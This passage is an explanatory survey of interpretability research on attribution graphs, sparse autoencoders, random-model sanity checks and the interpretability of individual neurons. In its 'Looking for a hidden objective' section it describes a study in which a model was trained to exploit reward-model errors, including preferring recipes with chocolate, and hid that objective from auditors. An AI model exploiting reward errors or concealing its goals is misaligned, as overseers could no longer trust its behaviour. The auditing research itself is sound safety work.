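Sources, targets and scores form a graph, which is usually too large to read. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each score and rescale the scores going into each target so that they sum to 1. If $\hat A$ is the matrix of rescaled scores, the influence along routes of every length is

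$$B=\hat A+\hat A^2+\hat A^3+\cdots=(I-\hat A)^{-1}-I.$$

They keep the parts with the most influence on the output. Because influence is calculated from absolute values, a source can rank high even if its effects cancel out. For example, a source might activate two features, one of which adds 2 to a logit while the other subtracts 2. The source would have maximum influence but no net effect on the logit.

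The researchers acknowledge more serious limits. Because the attention patterns stay fixed, the graph can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. It omits inactive features, even if their inactivity mattered, and its errors have no interpretation. The transcoder may also reach the model's answer by a different method. Without prompt-specific corrections, their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model led to the same next token as the original in only about half of cases. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the team reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

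*Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) works on the missing attention patterns by training additional transcoders to reproduce them in GPT-2. These transcoders generally use about 10 to 20 active features per token.

### Different autoencoders, different features

The features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a language model depend partly on the autoencoder's random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their seed. With a dictionary of 131,000 features at one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. If the features belonged to the model, autoencoders trained on the same model should have found the same ones.

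Paulo and Belrose found the same problem in several layers of three models. Autoencoders trained with the activity penalty were more consistent than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but not a complete list of the features the model uses. Good performance doesn't show that an autoencoder has found those features either, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that autoencoders can behave alike without having the same features.

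The 30% figure counts all features equally, though some matter much more than others. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) estimated the probability that each feature would reappear in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and preserve its predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare surface details of the text.

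But unstable features can still reflect real structure in the model. Suppose part of a model's activity lies in a plane and points in every direction equally often. An autoencoder could approximate it with six evenly spaced directions, or equally well with the same six rotated by ten degrees. Two training runs could therefore recover the same plane without sharing any features. Gerasimov and colleagues found this kind of agreement in artificial data with known features. As with rotated columns, a score for the whole group may be reliable even when the scores for individual features aren't.

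#### Larger dictionaries

The size of the dictionary also changes the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of these features improved the smaller autoencoder's performance, so it had been missing information. Others could replace similar features it already had.

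When Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the larger dictionary's features, many of them split into simpler parts, so they weren't basic units either. A feature for "Einstein", for instance, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The activity penalty helps explain why features merge. Suppose a model represents red objects as a 1 in one direction and square objects as a 1 in a perpendicular direction. With separate features for "red" and "square", a red square adds $2\lambda$ to the loss. A single "red square" feature that points diagonally has an activity of $\sqrt2$, so it adds only about $1.41\lambda$ and reconstructs the same numbers. If the dictionary has room, adding this feature lowers the loss, even though the model represents only colour and shape.

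Researchers can check an autoencoder's learned features directly on artificial data, where they know the true features. In one test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. A good approximation of a model's activity is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the right features.

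#### Several explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's behaviour has only one valid explanation. They studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

For example, a network might take two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and return 1 if exactly one is 1. It calculates $h_1=a+b$ and $h_2=\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$.

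| Inputs equal to 1 | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output, $h_1-2h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two analysts could give different explanations that both fit every row. One might say that $h_1$ detects "at least one", $h_2$ detects "both", and the network combines them to get "one but not both". The other might say that the network does binary addition, in which $h_1$ counts the ones, $h_2$ is the carry, and the output is the last digit.

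An intervention can help here. Suppose only one input is 1, and the analyst replaces $h_1$ with its value from a run where both are 1. If $h_1$ meant only "at least one", the output would stay the same, because at least one input is 1 in both runs. The output instead rises from 1 to 2, which favours the counting explanation. But Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms could match the same network even under a causal test. They suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is only to predict and control the network.

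### Convincing labels on random networks

A label can also be accurate without showing that the model has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, much as the earlier tests of saliency maps used randomized image networks. In many settings, labels for the random models scored about as well as labels for trained ones.

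Even a network with random weights turns different words into different numbers, so an autoencoder can use those numbers to find a feature that is active on the word "river". The label "the word river" would be correct and predict the feature's activity well, although the network has learned nothing about rivers. The usual scores measure how well a label fits a feature's activity, not whether the model learned the feature in training or uses it.

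Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random models and measuring how abstract the features are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomizes parts of the autoencoder itself. These partly random autoencoders perform nearly as well as fully trained ones on common tests, including tests of label quality.

### Interventions that matched the labels

Better evidence for a label comes from changing the feature and checking whether the output changes as the label implies. Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how Anthropic set a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" to an artificially high level in its model Claude. Claude's replies then mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. This shows that the feature can affect the output as expected, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary levels.

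*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a more specific test, in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph included features labelled "Texas" between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The new answer matched the label of the substituted features, which is much less likely to happen by accident than a mere disruption of the original answer.

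This kind of control may not require a dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found small sets of ordinary neurons that correspond to steps in the same kind of reasoning, and changed the model's answers by adjusting those neurons.

Knowing what activates a feature isn't always enough to predict its effect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour.

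### Looking for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether such tools can help investigators who don't know what they are looking for. They taught a language model about invented errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One of these errors was giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the errors, and it also exploited others that the training hadn't rewarded.

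Four teams searched for anything worrying in the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three found the hidden objective, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

This is good evidence that autoencoders can be useful in an open-ended search. It doesn't show how much they contributed, because the successful teams could also see the training data. The search may also have been easier than a real one, since the researchers had planted an objective that the training documents described.

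Google DeepMind's results were less encouraging. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They compared classifiers that used autoencoder features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers fitted to labelled examples. The probe did better on kinds of prompt that were not in its training data. Training the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team then made autoencoders a lower research priority.

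These results are compatible with the auditing exercise. DeepMind's researchers knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples, so they could train a probe directly. The auditors had neither, and a dictionary of labelled features helped them decide what to investigate. The DeepMind study is still a serious problem for the idea that autoencoders find the features a model uses, because such features should have made detection at least as reliable.

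### The case for individual neurons

Some researchers now argue that neurons are interpretable enough to study without a dictionary. Neurons avoid one of the problems with autoencoders, since everyone who examines the same model gets the same neurons. Their axes also aren't arbitrary, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the model computes.

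In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence against neurons. One neuron in an image network was famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed unrelated. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes.

Cammarata used AI tools to examine neurons in Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says the percentages depend on how much weak activity the analyst includes and on what counts as one job.

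Comparing results on the same model gives a better idea of the change. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023. Cammarata now estimates, from a new random sample of 500 neurons in that model, that about 70% have one main meaning. The sampling margin of error is about four percentage points, but the tools and the definition of an interpretable neuron also changed. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi also warns against comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures directly.

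According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. This is a danger because a broad enough description can cover almost any mixture. The V-shape description does better because it also fits the neuron's response to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and its opposite response to rounded shapes.

The number of meanings also depends on how finely a method divides them. *NeuronScope* (2026) is designed to separate a neuron's responses into distinct meanings. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a simplified version of the method found an average of about five per neuron.

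#### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic, look at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. Let $w$ be the fixed pattern that a neuron adds to the residual stream. To translate $w$ into words, they use the J-lens, a method from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens uses the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final layer $L$:

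$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and the average covers many texts and all tokens $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Multiplying $w$ by $J_\ell$ and converting the result to logits shows which words the neuron tends to make more likely.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks much simpler when described by its effect on the output than by what activates it. It pushes the output toward "John" both when the prompt is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. These prompts have little in common, and an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

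Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one meaning. The J-lens is also an average over many texts, so it could miss an effect that occurs only in an unusual context.

They tested their interpretations of the neurons by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, which fits the earlier evidence of redundancy. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so they could still be interpreted even though the fact's storage was spread out.

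*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) applies neurons to practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with the original model's also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

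#### Predicting neurons from their descriptions

Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay tests descriptions of neurons more directly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its groups of neurons for each token. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each one. The researchers then tested the descriptions in several ways:

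- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model predicted the neuron's activity on each token, and the researchers used these predictions in place of the real activity. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage from removing it, measured against the most that could be repaired.
- A model wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

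The second and third tests are particularly useful, because a vague label is unlikely to predict activity token by token or produce record activity. The first is easier to pass. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of every thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron is strongly active. In ordinary text, the judge will wrongly flag about 50 passages for each one it correctly identifies.

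Tigges and colleagues also found that the strongest activations matter most to the model's predictions. When they set all but the strongest 7.8% of activations in the selected groups of neurons to zero, the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by 2.9%. This matters for labelling because the descriptions are more accurate for strong activations than for weak ones.

### Disputes over the neuron results

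The 7.8% figure comes from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons per token. So even if individual neurons become easier to understand, explaining one prediction may involve many more of them.

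Not all Anthropic researchers describe neurons as simple units. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from the Transformer Circuits Thread, says that each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on context. This fits Cammarata's view less well than it fits Shone and Dunlap's result, which allows a neuron to contribute different things at different times.

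Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that understanding part of what each neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron that detects pointed objects could play a quite different role when another neuron is also active. Labels for single neurons can miss such combinations, just as changing one column at a time can miss a joint effect.

The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that researchers wanted to understand models partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. An average over ordinary text can hide what happens in rare situations. If the whole 2.9% rise in loss came from 1% of the tokens, the loss on those tokens would rise by nearly three times the model's average loss.
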